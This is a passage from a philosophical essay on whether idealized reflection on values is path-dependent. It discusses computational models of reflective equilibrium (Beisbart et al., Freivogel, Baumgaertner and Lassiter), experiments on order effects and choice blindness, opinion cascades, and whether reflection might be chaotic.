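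An idealized person with a good enough memory and a complete library could avoid all of these problems, but philosophical reflection also departs from the Bayesian pattern in a way that is harder to remove. The standard Bayesian reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from their beliefs, whereas many philosophical arguments work by pointing out consequences that a person had missed. A perfect Bayesian, for example, would never have held all three of Giovanni's judgements, because they are inconsistent. In a footnote, McPherson cites Bonevac for the claim that ways of updating that avoid path dependence typically have other objectionable features. Having to work out every implication of one's values before reflecting on them would be a serious drawback of this kind.

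The Bayesian also needs hypotheses that are true or false. A moral realist can treat "people must help distant strangers" as such a hypothesis. A subjectivist could ask how likely it is that Giovanni would accept the principle after ideal reflection, but this assumes that his reflection would have a definite result.

Even where it applies, the Bayesian result does not count against Kelly and McGrath. Suppose two people start with odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 9 and agree about how strong each piece of evidence is. If the evidence doubles their odds, they end at 2 to 1 and 2 to 9. Each person can reach only one result, but their odds still differ by a factor of nine.

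### Scoring every option

To find out how reflective equilibrium itself behaves, someone has to state its rules exactly. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, do this in a model that a computer can run. A topic is a list of sentences and their negations, together with a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person has commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The commitments may conflict with one another in ways the person hasn't noticed. Every combination of commitments and theory gets a score:

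Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

The three weights add up to 1, and the other terms measure the following:

- A, for account, is how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. It equals 1 − (D/N)², where N is the number of sentences, not counting negations. D goes up by 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for every implication on which the person has no view.
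- S, for systematicity, rewards theories that imply a lot from few principles. It equals 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
- F, for faithfulness, is how far the person has kept their initial commitments. It equals 1 − (d/N)², where d is the number of initial commitments they have dropped or denied.

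The person first keeps their commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score. They then keep that theory and pick the commitments with the highest score, and they alternate until neither step changes anything. If options tie for the highest score, the person keeps their current one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random. Since every change raises the score and there are only finitely many combinations, the process always stops.

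The process doesn't always end in a full equilibrium. In a full equilibrium, the score is the highest available from the initial commitments, and the final commitments are exactly what the theory implies. Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points on one small topic. It reached the highest available score in 95% of the runs, and 75% of those runs ended in a full equilibrium.

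Freivogel illustrates the model with four sentences about killing one person to save five:

- s₁: A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages.
- s₂: A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- s₃: A bystander must not push a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save five workmen.
- s₄: A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

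The principle s₄ implies s₁, s₃ and the denial of s₂. Suppose someone accepts s₁, s₂ and s₃, has no view about s₄, and gives account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10. They could adopt s₄ as their whole theory. It contradicts one of their commitments and has one implication on which they have no view (s₄ itself), so D is 1.3. Or they could turn their three judgements into three principles. This would fit the judgements almost perfectly, but it would hardly be a theory. The scores are as follows:

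| Theory | Commitments | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, s₂ and s₃ | s₁, s₂, s₃ | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |
| s₄ | s₁, s₂, s₃ | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| s₄ | s₁, not s₂, s₃, s₄ | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

They therefore adopt s₄. They then do best to accept everything it implies, so they give up the judgement that the bystander may divert the trolley. This slightly reduces faithfulness but makes the fit perfect. No further change would raise the score, and they have reached a full equilibrium.

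The answer depends on the weights. If account gets 0.70 and systematicity 0.20, the three separate principles score 0.946 at the first step and s₄ only 0.926. The person keeps all three judgements, concludes that s₄ is false, and stops with a score of 0.95. They could have scored 0.994 by accepting s₄ and everything it implies, but that requires changing their theory and their commitments at the same time, and the procedure changes only one of them at each step. An idealizer can fairly reply that this person hasn't finished reflecting. A better reasoner would look beyond the next step and reach s₄ with either set of weights.

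### A tie that lasts

A better reasoner can't escape a real tie in this way. Beisbart and colleagues construct such a tie with two conflicting principles, P and Q, and five other sentences, a to e. P implies a, b, c and the denial of d. Q implies c, d, e and the denial of b. Someone accepts all five sentences and has no view about P or Q. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

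Two theories tie for the best score at the first step, one consisting of Q and a, the other of P and e. Suppose the random choice falls on Q and a. The person accepts everything this theory implies and so gives up b. The theory then fits so well that keeping a as an extra principle is no longer worth the loss of simplicity, so they drop a from the theory. They then drop a from their commitments too, since nothing in the theory supports it. They end up accepting Q, c, d and e and denying P and b.

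If the choice had gone the other way, they would have ended up accepting P, a, b and c and denying Q and d. Both endpoints score 0.992. They agree only about c and contradict each other about P, Q, b and d. On a and e, one endpoint has a view and the other has none. Nothing in this model undoes the random choice, whereas Giovanni could later come across an argument that undid his coin toss.

The tie is easily broken. If the person had started by denying d instead of accepting it, their commitments would have conflicted with Q but not with P, and P would have been the only endpoint. The model also treats every commitment as equally strong. Beisbart and colleagues say it would be straightforward to give commitments different weights, and this would break many ties. Someone slightly more confident of b than of d would have a reason to choose P. But if Giovanni is only roughly 80% sure of each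 of two judgements, a model that assigns 80.1% to one and 79.9% to the other breaks the tie with a difference that his rough confidence doesn't support.

### How often ties matter

Freivogel used the same model to find out how common such cases are. A program generated 13,000 random topics, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments, and two random sets of initial commitments for each topic, for a total of 26,000 setups. Wherever there was a tie, the program followed every branch.

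Of the 26,000 setups, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, and Freivogel counts only these. In 10,440 of them (about 77%), the starting point led to a single endpoint however the ties were broken. In the other 23%, the tie-breaks affected the result. Starting from different commitments made a much bigger difference. In 2,444 pairs of setups, both members had exactly one endpoint, but only 648 of those pairs (about 27%) shared it.

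These percentages leave out the 12,379 setups that never reached a full equilibrium. Freivogel's reason is that critics can't blame the method for results that fall short of its own standards. This is reasonable if the question is whether the best results are unique. But some of the setups with one full equilibrium may also have had branches that ended in a worse state, and a person reflecting in real life would not necessarily know which kind of branch they were on.

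Different endpoints may still be compatible. Freivogel counts two sets of commitments as compatible if someone could accept everything in both without contradiction. The program compared every endpoint of one member of a pair with every endpoint of the other, which produced 7,368 comparisons. The initial sets were compatible in 7% of these comparisons, and the endpoints in 31%. Reflection made 27% of the incompatible pairs compatible and 17% of the compatible pairs incompatible. Compatible pairs became incompatible when the only theories that could accommodate both people were very unsystematic, so each person chose a more systematic theory that excluded the other's.

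The increase in compatible pairs from 7% to 31% probably overstates how much people moved toward each other. A set of commitments that contradicts itself is incompatible with every other set, and many of the random starting sets did contradict themselves. Some pairs could therefore become compatible just because each person removed the contradictions in their own views. The average similarity between two people's commitments, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose more modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57, and 69% of the pairs of endpoints still contradicted each other.

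Freivogel also tested the objection that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. A person can accept, deny or have no view about each of seven sentences, which gives 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 possible starting sets, excluding the empty one. The program ran all of them on each of 30 topics. Per topic, a median of 870 starting sets reached a full equilibrium, and the median number of different endpoints was 22. In one topic, 1,143 starting sets led to 22 endpoints, and 23 starting sets led to a typical endpoint.

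That is a large reduction, although part of it comes from the definition of full equilibrium. An endpoint has to contain exactly what some theory implies, which rules out most combinations of opinions before anyone starts reflecting. Together, the 22 endpoints also included every sentence and its negation in each of the 30 topics, so a critic could find an equilibrium in favour of any claim on the list. But only 8 of 30,879 starting points led to a group of endpoints that between them affirmed and denied every sentence, so a single person could almost never go either way on everything.

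### Other weights and larger topics

The main results use weights that Freivogel chose because they often led to full equilibria. Four other sets of weights gave these results:

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Starts with one endpoint | Pairs sharing an endpoint | Compatible pairs, before and after | Median number of endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18%, 57% | 16 |
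| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13%, 23% | 55 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13%, 30% | 33 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 (main results) | 77% | 27% | 7%, 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5%, 31% | 32 |

The share of starting points with a single endpoint hardly changes, but agreement between people varies a lot and is greatest when systematicity has the most weight. Freivogel's explanation is that few simple theories have many implications, so people who insist on one have less room to differ.

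This helps defenders of reflective equilibrium more than it helps idealizing subjectivists, who, as Carlsmith argued, can't defend simple ethical theories as more likely to be true. If Giovanni doesn't much care whether his values form a system, a weight of 0.55 on systematicity produces agreement by assigning him a preference he doesn't have. The simulated people also share the same weights. Two people who weighed simplicity differently would have one more reason to reach different endpoints.

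Real topics involve many more than seven sentences. Freivogel mentions a detailed application of reflective equilibrium to a precautionary principle that involves more than a hundred elements. That would allow more than 3¹⁰⁰ combinations of opinions, too many for the program to search. Freivogel also expects more ties as the number of sentences grows.

As a rough calculation, suppose a person's values divide into ten unrelated topics, each with a 77% chance of having a single endpoint. The chance that all ten do is only about 7%. But on average fewer than three of the ten would have more than one endpoint, so any two sets of values the person could end up with would agree completely on most topics. If the topics were connected, a firm conclusion about one might settle a tie in another, or a tie in one might spread to the rest. The simulations don't show which is more common.

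### Judging one case at a time

The order of the arguments can't affect these simulations. At each step, the program compares every possible theory, or every possible set of commitments, so ties are the only source of path dependence. People, by contrast, usually think about one case at a time and adjust their principles as they go.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a model of this piecemeal kind. A case is a list of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of features in which a case can differ from the central one and still be covered. With 32 central cases and four useful levels of tolerance, there are 128 possible equilibria, excluding the trivial ones in which an agent accepts every case or rejects every case. Two agents who each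 picked one of the 128 at random would have about a 0.8% chance of picking the same one.

An agent starts with a principle and goes through the cases one by one. It may have an intuition that a case belongs under the principle, an intuition that it doesn't, or no intuition. If its intuition agrees with the principle, or if it has none, it accepts or rejects the case as the principle directs. If they conflict, it can do one of four things:

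- move the central case by as little as possible
- change the tolerance
- suppress the intuition and follow the principle
- postpone the case, which loses its intuition before the agent returns to it

Some agents nearly always changed their central case, others nearly always changed their tolerance, and a third group picked from the four options at random. No agent ever reopened a case, so a new principle had to fit every verdict the agent had already reached, including verdicts on cases it had no intuition about.

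A smaller example with four features shows why order matters. Francene is working out which holidays she likes by considering whether a place is by the sea, warm, cheap and urban. Her central case is a warm, cheap seaside village, and she accepts places that differ from it in at most one feature. She then feels strongly drawn to a warm, cheap inland city, which differs from the village in two. She can include the city by changing one feature of her central case, making it either a seaside city or an inland village.

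Suppose she had already considered the seaside city. She had no particular feeling about it, but she accepted it because it differed from her central case in only one way. She can't now choose the inland village as her central case, because it wouldn't cover the seaside city. So she chooses the seaside city as her central case, and when she gets to the inland village she rejects it. If she had considered the inland village first, she would have ended up accepting inland villages and rejecting seaside cities. Her feelings are the same either way. The result depends on which of the two places she considered first, although she had no feelings about either.

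### What the agents had to share

Baumgaertner and Lassiter put ten agents in each simulation and counted how many different equilibria they reached. When the agents began with different principles, the average was close to ten, so almost no two agents agreed. Averaged over the other settings, the lowest count for agents with different principles was higher than the highest count for agents who began with the same one.

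Agents who started with the same principle came close to full agreement only when they also considered the cases in the same order, handled conflicts in the same way, had intuitions about the same proportion of cases, and agreed on which features were less important and should change first. Under these conditions, agents who mostly changed their central case or mostly changed their tolerance did well, while those who picked a response at random did worst. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to share so much.

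Agents with more intuitions agreed less, even though more judgements might be expected to rule out more principles and leave fewer equilibria. Without any intuitions, agents who began with the same principle would sort all 32 cases by it and finish in the same place. Each intuition can conflict with the principle, and each conflict gives agents a chance to change it in different ways. Changing the tolerance caused less divergence than moving the central case, because there are only four levels of tolerance but the central case can move in many directions.

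In most of the simulations, the intuitions were also random. A random pattern of verdicts on 32 cases will almost never match any of the 128 principles, so an agent couldn't satisfy all its intuitions when it had many. Extra intuitions therefore behaved more like noise than evidence.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter therefore tried giving agents intuitions that followed a pattern. Agents had intuitions to accept only cases with a certain feature and to reject only cases without it. This increased agreement when agents had intuitions about up to a tenth of the cases, but made no noticeable difference when they had more. However, none of the 128 principles can express the pattern. Each principle covers its central case and the case that differs from it only in the key feature, and one of these two must lack that feature. An agent with many such intuitions therefore had to override some of them, even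 though they fitted together perfectly. People can simply say that the feature is required, so the result doesn't show that people with many coherent moral judgements would also diverge.

### How the designs affect the results

The two models' results seem to conflict on how much reflection brings people together, but the models start from opposite assumptions. Beisbart and colleagues let a person consider everything at once and revise anything, which makes order irrelevant, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter make every verdict permanent, which builds in path dependence. Baumgaertner and Lassiter advise against ranking the models because they think the two represent different processes. The starting points aren't comparable either. Freivogel's pairs of people usually began with incompatible commitments and became somewhat more alike, whereas the ten agents in most of Baumgaertner and Lassiter's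 results began with the same principle and could only stay together or move apart.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that their simplifications favour the method, so real people would find it even harder to reach a shared equilibrium. This seems right about reaching any equilibrium at all, since an agent that never reopens a case is sure to finish. But permanent verdicts make it harder for two agents to reach the same equilibrium, because an early accident constrains everything that follows. If Francene could go back to the places she had no feelings about, she would see that both of her possible principles suit her tastes equally well. She would still have to choose between them, but the order of her thoughts would no longer have to determine her choice.

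Reflecting in small steps doesn't in itself produce different endpoints. In the trolley example, someone who has adopted s₄ and revises their commitments one at a time could begin by dropping s₂, denying it, or accepting s₄ as a commitment. Each of these first steps raises the score, and all three lead to the same equilibrium. Order matters when an early step is irreversible, or when reversing it would mean passing through a state that looks worse, as it did for the person who got stuck at 0.95.

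Freivogel suggests building versions of the scoring model that search only nearby options. They would be more like people's actual reflection and could handle many more sentences, but with so many sentences nobody could check whether a result was the best available. Both sets of simulations also leave out interaction between people. Someone who learns that an equally careful person has reached a different equilibrium might have a reason to start again. Freivogel leaves open whether this would produce consensus or polarization, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that such interaction explains much of the agreement in real communities.

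For idealized values, the scoring model is the better guide to order effects, because an idealized person has time to reopen any question and no reason to protect an arbitrary early verdict. That answers much of McPherson's worry, provided that the person can eventually consider a complete list of cases and arguments. Beisbart and colleagues assume that the list of relevant sentences is fixed from the beginning. But people invent new cases and concepts as they reflect, and what they invent depends on what they already think. Someone who has accepted s₄ might spend years on the difference between killing and letting die, while someone who has rejected it might turn to how many people there should be. If, as Rawls suspected, there is no complete list for both of them to work through, order could still affect where they ended up, even if they had perfect memories and reopened every question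 they had ever considered.

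## What experiments on people show

Researchers can change the order in which people consider moral questions, or secretly alter one of their answers, and see how much difference it makes, though they cannot give anyone unlimited time and a complete list of arguments.

Many experiments on order use two cases like those in Freivogel's trolley example. In Switch, a bystander diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. In Push, a bystander saves the five by pushing a man into the boxcar's path. Most people condemn the push in either order, but their view of Switch depends on which case they read first. Those who start with Switch usually accept it, while those who start with Push tend to disapprove of Switch too. Mihailov (2023) points out that people can come to reject an action they usually accept even though none of its relevant features has changed.

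### Philosophers and the order of cases

An idealizer might expect people who are good at reflecting to resist this. Cushman and Greene (2011) describe ordinary moral thinking as a tug-of-war between intuitions and principles, much like the search for reflective equilibrium. They raise the possibility that philosophers have ordinary intuitions but are exceptionally good at telling the good ones from the bad.

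The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this on about 280 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, along with other academics and members of the public. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, report order effects of similar size in all three groups. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the share of each group that rated Switch and Push as morally equivalent:

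| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who specialized or had competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. They told a random half to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. Everyone rated the actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The average rating of Push differed by only 0.3 points. The share of people who gave Push and Switch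 the same rating rose from 24% to 45% when Push came first.

The instructions made people think for longer, doubling the median time on the first case from 49 to 98 seconds, and people became less likely to rate the two cases the same. But the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem well, who called themselves experts on it, or who said they already had a stable opinion about it. Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share giving equal ratings went from 26% to 56%, compared with 42% to 52% for other philosophers. There were only 99 specialists, so their larger shift may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that expertise helps.

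The same people also chose between two responses to a disaster. One would save a fixed number of the people at risk, and the other was a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the question described how many people would die, and 32% chose it when an equivalent question described how many would be saved. Philosophers who knew about framing effects could presumably see through the wording, yet it affected them about as much as anyone else. This makes it harder for an idealizer to say, as with the surgeon's two ways of describing an operation, that a fully informed person would see through the wording.

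David Mandel has suggested that such answers may be reasonable, because people might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If so, people should give the same answers whenever the wording is the same. But those who had already answered a question with the opposite wording gave noticeably different answers, which fits better with their first answer influencing their second.

In a reply to critics, Schwitzgebel (2015) agreed that two studies by the same pair of researchers were not decisive and that other laboratories needed to test their result. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later research has confirmed the result.

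### From cases to principles

An order effect that lasts for a minute does not by itself change where anyone's reflection ends up. It could do so if people based principles on the judgements it affected and then used those principles to judge further cases.

In the 2012 experiment, philosophers seemed to do this. After the cases, participants considered the doctrine of double effect, the view that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine would explain why pushing the man is worse than diverting the boxcar. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed it if they had seen Switch first, and 46% if they had seen Push first. The experiment also varied the order of two cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl.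 Endorsement of the doctrine was 70% when the order of both pairs encouraged people to treat similar cases differently, and 28% when both orders encouraged equal treatment. Among PhDs in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

A commenter, Jeremy Pierce, asked how this differed from the proper way of doing ethics, in which people look for principles that fit their judgements. Schwitzgebel answered that the judgements depended on something the philosophers themselves would not accept as relevant. Both seem right. The philosophers may have followed the method of reflective equilibrium faithfully and still adopted different principles because they read the cases in different orders.

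But the effect on principles didn't replicate. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. The 95% confidence interval excludes a difference of more than about 6 points in the expected direction, whereas the original difference was 16. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that the conditions differed from those of the original study. The 2015 study had no cases about moral luck, the disaster questions came between the trolley cases and the principles, and half the participants were told to reflect. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, too few to settle whether the first result was a fluke.

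The failure matters because people answered the question about the doctrine after they had seen everything, whereas they rated the first case before seeing the rest. As Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood have pointed out, someone who rates Switch differently after reading Push may have learned something from Push, so only answers given after people have seen everything can show that order matters once they have all the information. Schwitzgebel doubts, plausibly, that experts learned anything from two familiar cases that could justify changing their minds. Even so, the experiments give much better evidence that order affects judgements along the way than that it affects the principles people adopt at the end.

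### Unsteady opinions or different endpoints

Horne and Livengood also doubted that reading two short cases would permanently change what a philosopher thinks. Schwitzgebel agrees. He claims that philosophers' opinions are unstable, so order might push them one way today and the other way next month. This instability is less threatening to idealized values than it sounds, because if Giovanni's view of a case varies around a steady average, he can consider the case on many occasions and in many orders, and the variation will mostly cancel out.

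It won't cancel out if he relies on one occasion and moves on. Schwitzgebel suggests in the comments that even a 20% chance of instability is worrying when an argument depends on several such judgements. If five independent judgements each have an 80% chance of being stable, the chance that all five are stable is about 33%.

Regina Rini finds it puzzling that experts show the order effect at all. If somebody asks Peter Singer whether it is consistent to save a drowning child and ignore distant poverty, he can recall the answer he has given for decades, and order shouldn't affect what he remembers. Rini suspects that the effect comes from philosophers who have never settled on an answer to the trolley problem and don't base any theories on it. The philosophers in the 2015 study who said their opinions were stable were just as susceptible, but Rini replies that few professionals like to call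 their own opinions unstable, so these reports may not be much use. Schwitzgebel guesses that people who have written several articles on the trolley problem would not shift, but there are too few of them to test this easily.

Order might have a more lasting effect on a whole discipline. In comments on Schwitzgebel's 2012 post, Mike Otsuka discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's case in which the side track loops back toward the five, so that the boxcar has to hit the one person in order to stop. Many moral philosophers think it permissible to divert the boxcar here too. Otsuka suggests that they might think otherwise if they had first met a looping case alongside a case like Push. When he presented the cases to his students that way, most of those willing to give an opinion said that killing the one person was impermissible. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a show of hands in one lecture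 course, and no second class heard the cases in the usual order. In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong relationship between the order in which authors presented the cases and the views they defended.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Researchers can also study path dependence by disturbing someone's opinion slightly and seeing whether it recovers. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did this with a conjuring trick. They asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a strip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing different statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed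 to have agreed that such monitoring should be allowed.

Each participant discussed two reversed statements. Participants corrected about 47% of the reversals, including a few that they mentioned only after the experimenters explained the trick. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original view so clearly that three independent raters all agreed on which side they were defending. People corrected more reversals when their original answers were strong, but they still missed nearly a third when those answers were at either end of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than the rest.

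Hall and colleagues explained the trick straight away, so they couldn't find out whether anyone's views would have stayed reversed. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week before telling people. Their 140 participants marked their opinions about Swedish political issues on a tablet, which secretly moved two of the marks to the other side of the scale. Participants then went over their answers with an experimenter and could change any that looked wrong. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people. In both, participants accepted about half of the altered answers. The table gives the share of later ratings that were on the opposite side from the person's original answer:

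| Type of answer | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The table probably exaggerates the effect, because people tended to accept alterations to answers they were less confident about, and those opinions may have been more likely to drift anyway. The tablet altered answers at random, so it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, whether or not people corrected them, with the unaltered ones. On that comparison, a few moments of false feedback still shifted ratings by a surprisingly large amount, about 13 points out of 100 after a few minutes and 5 after a week in the first experiment, and about 12 and 7 in the second.

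Half the participants also had to explain their answers. Among accepted alterations, giving reasons added about ten points to the initial shift, and Strandberg and colleagues conclude that people partly talked themselves into their new opinions. This would be a problem for reflection, since arguing for a view is supposed to test it. However, participants who had to give reasons corrected more of the alterations, so they may have accepted mainly those on weaker opinions. Across all altered answers, giving reasons added only about three points, which could be chance. In the second experiment, people who spent longer defending an accepted alteration didn't change their views detectably more.

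In the opening toy example, anyone pushed across zero moves to the opposite attractor and never returns. The participants mostly didn't behave this way, since their ratings moved back toward their original views during the week. In both experiments, the excess of reversed opinions compared with unaltered answers fell by roughly half, from 62 to 29 percentage points and from 54 to 30. If it kept halving every week, less than two points would remain after another month, but it might also have levelled off, and two measurements aren't enough to tell which. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, used a similar trick with people's choices between faces. Strandberg and colleagues report that it changed preferences at first but had no effect a week later.

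### Early movers in groups

A passing influence on one person can last if other people respond to it before it fades. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tested this on American Democrats and Republicans. They chose twenty statements on topics about which people had few existing opinions, such as robot lawyers and banning cryptocurrencies. They divided 2,271 people at random among ten separate online "worlds". In eight worlds, participants could see which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree with each statement. In the other two, they could not.

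The parties disagreed at least twice as much in the worlds with social influence as in the worlds without it, but which party took which side varied. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. In one world, most Democrats endorsed a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four other worlds the reverse was true. The chance that the same party favoured a statement in any two worlds with social influence was close to 50%.

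The first ten people to respond strongly influenced the final result. The gap between the parties among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who responded later. The gap in the worlds without influence predicted the final result less well, although Macy and colleagues give two different figures for that correlation, 0.18 and 0.43.

In a second experiment, 2,310 people had to pick an explanation for their party's position and predict which party would agree more, before giving their own opinion. Macy and colleagues offered $100 for the best predictions to make people pay more attention to earlier participants, but the prize seems to have had the opposite effect. The correlation with the first ten people fell to 0.42, while the correlation with the worlds without influence was 0.69. The researchers think the extra tasks drew attention to what the statements said. If so,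 even a little thought about content made the result depend less on who happened to answer first.

The experiment's design also made early accidents hard to undo. In an earlier experiment called Music Lab, songs that became hits in one online world flopped in others. A later analysis by Arnout van de Rijt found that those worlds were gradually becoming more like worlds without social influence, as people who downloaded unpopular songs pushed them up the charts. Macy and colleagues avoided this by showing only which party was ahead, not by how much, so a few dissenters couldn't weaken the signal. They found no convergence between worlds. They defend the design as realistic, since people usually know which party supports a policy without knowing exact figures. The design is a reasonable model of party politics but a poor model of ideal reflection, because participants learned who agreed with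 a statement and heard no arguments for or against it.

The 2025 paper *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* uses a mathematical model to show how the same thing could happen even if the parties' original opinions didn't differ. If both groups start evenly split between two options, and their members like to agree with their own side and disagree with the other, a few people changing their minds can lead everyone to divide along party lines. Like zero in the toy example, the even split is an endpoint that lasts only if nothing disturbs it.

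### Stable opinions and deliberation

Outside the laboratory, political opinions are often very stable. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study by Sears and Funk that followed people for almost four decades and found that their party affiliation did not change. Only a minority of their opinions on particular issues fluctuated, and these changed gradually and consistently. This is evidence against the idea that people's values depend on whichever argument they heard last.

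But the stability of someone's values over time doesn't show that they would have reached the same values by another route. In the worlds with social influence, the parties' positions also persisted once formed, and they would have looked like deep convictions to anyone who saw only one world. Voting for the same party for forty years also doesn't show how forty years of careful reflection would affect someone's values.

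Deliberative polls come closer to measuring what people would think if they were better informed. The organizers give a broadly representative group balanced briefing materials and let them discuss the issues in moderated small groups and question experts. In 2019, a poll called America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered voters for a long weekend. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the most divisive issues, and the organizers used a control group to distinguish this shift from changes in national opinion.

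Discussion doesn't always moderate people's views. Research from the 1960s, which Strandberg and colleagues describe, found that groups often agreed on positions more extreme than the average of their members' original opinions. The 2019 result may have differed because of the mixture of people, the balanced materials and the moderators. An idealizer can say that good reflection requires these conditions, and the 2019 result is encouraging evidence that they bring some people's views together.

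However, this is evidence only of convergence between people, over a few days and on questions of policy. People who disagree about immigration because they have different facts can move closer together once they have the same facts, yet still care about different things. All the participants also used the same materials, so a single event could not show whether a different but equally fair set would have moved both parties somewhere else.

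### A closer test

The experimental results on ordinary reflection are fairly consistent. Order and false feedback affect people's judgements even when they try to think carefully, but the effects measured over a week shrink, and chance has its strongest lasting effects when people follow one another. An idealized person would not need to follow anyone, would have time to reconsider each case in every order, and would know about the psychological effects distorting their judgement. Fifteen extra seconds of thought is a very small step in that direction, so its failure to reduce order effects is little evidence of what a thousand years of thought would do.

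A better experiment would measure whether order effects shrink as reflection gets longer. Greene's argument against certain moral judgements, which McPherson used as an example, would be a good test because it could change how people assess everything they read later. Two randomly chosen groups could work through the same twenty arguments over several months, with Greene's argument first for one group and last for the other. Everyone could reread the arguments and withdraw earlier conclusions. The researchers would ask for their views every few weeks, and again a year after the last session. If the gap between the groups steadily closed, the effect of order would seem temporary. If it closed partway and then stayed constant, that would be the best evidence yet that order can affect the views people eventually settle on.

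Participants should also know what the researchers are looking for, as an ideal reasoner would. Aaron Maltais, another commenter on Schwitzgebel's post, proposed telling philosophers about order effects and letting them revise their answers. Schwitzgebel thought this might increase the effects by making people more anxious to be consistent, but found it just as easy to believe that it would reduce them.

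Such a study would need about 390 people in each group still taking part at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 55% support for a principle. Detecting a difference half that size would take nearly 1,600 per group. Few people would agree to spend months on moral philosophy, and those who did might be unusual.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind could miss some path dependence. Suppose hearing Greene's argument early makes half of the participants more utilitarian and the other half less so by the same amount. The group averages would be the same in both orders, even though every person's endpoint depended on the order. To detect this, the researchers would have to know beforehand which people would move which way, or take the same person through both orders from exactly the same starting point, which is possible with a language model but not with a human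 being.

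## Is reflection chaotic?

Comparing where two people's reflection ends makes sense only if it does end, and in 2013 Wei Dai pointed out that nobody knows whether it does. A person might have several final equilibria, depending on the order in which they consider arguments, or none, because their conclusions "keep wandering chaotically among several basins of attraction" as they revisit old arguments. Dai therefore preferred to speak of "the possibly null set of eventual reflective equilibria".

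Having no equilibrium would be worse for idealizing subjectivism than having several. Giovanni can look for what two endpoints have in common, but if he never settles, his idealized values depend on when he happens to stop.

Strictly speaking, though, reflection alone can't move someone from one basin to another, because anyone who starts in an attractor's basin stays there if the rules stay the same and nothing interferes. Someone who does cross must be under some outside influence, perhaps a new argument or a bad night's sleep. If there is no such influence, the positions they keep returning to aren't separate attractors. They may be points on one long cycle, or points that a chaotic path passes.

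They may also be resting places that are all slightly unstable. *A new type of irregular motion in a class of game dynamics* (Chawanya, 1995) describes a model in which the path repeatedly visits several unstable resting states in an irregular order, and the typical stay gets exponentially longer with each visit. If each stay lasted ten times as long as the one before, a person might be an egoist for a year, an altruist for ten years and an egoist again for a century. At a random moment they would almost certainly seem settled, but they would never reach an endpoint.

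### How small differences develop

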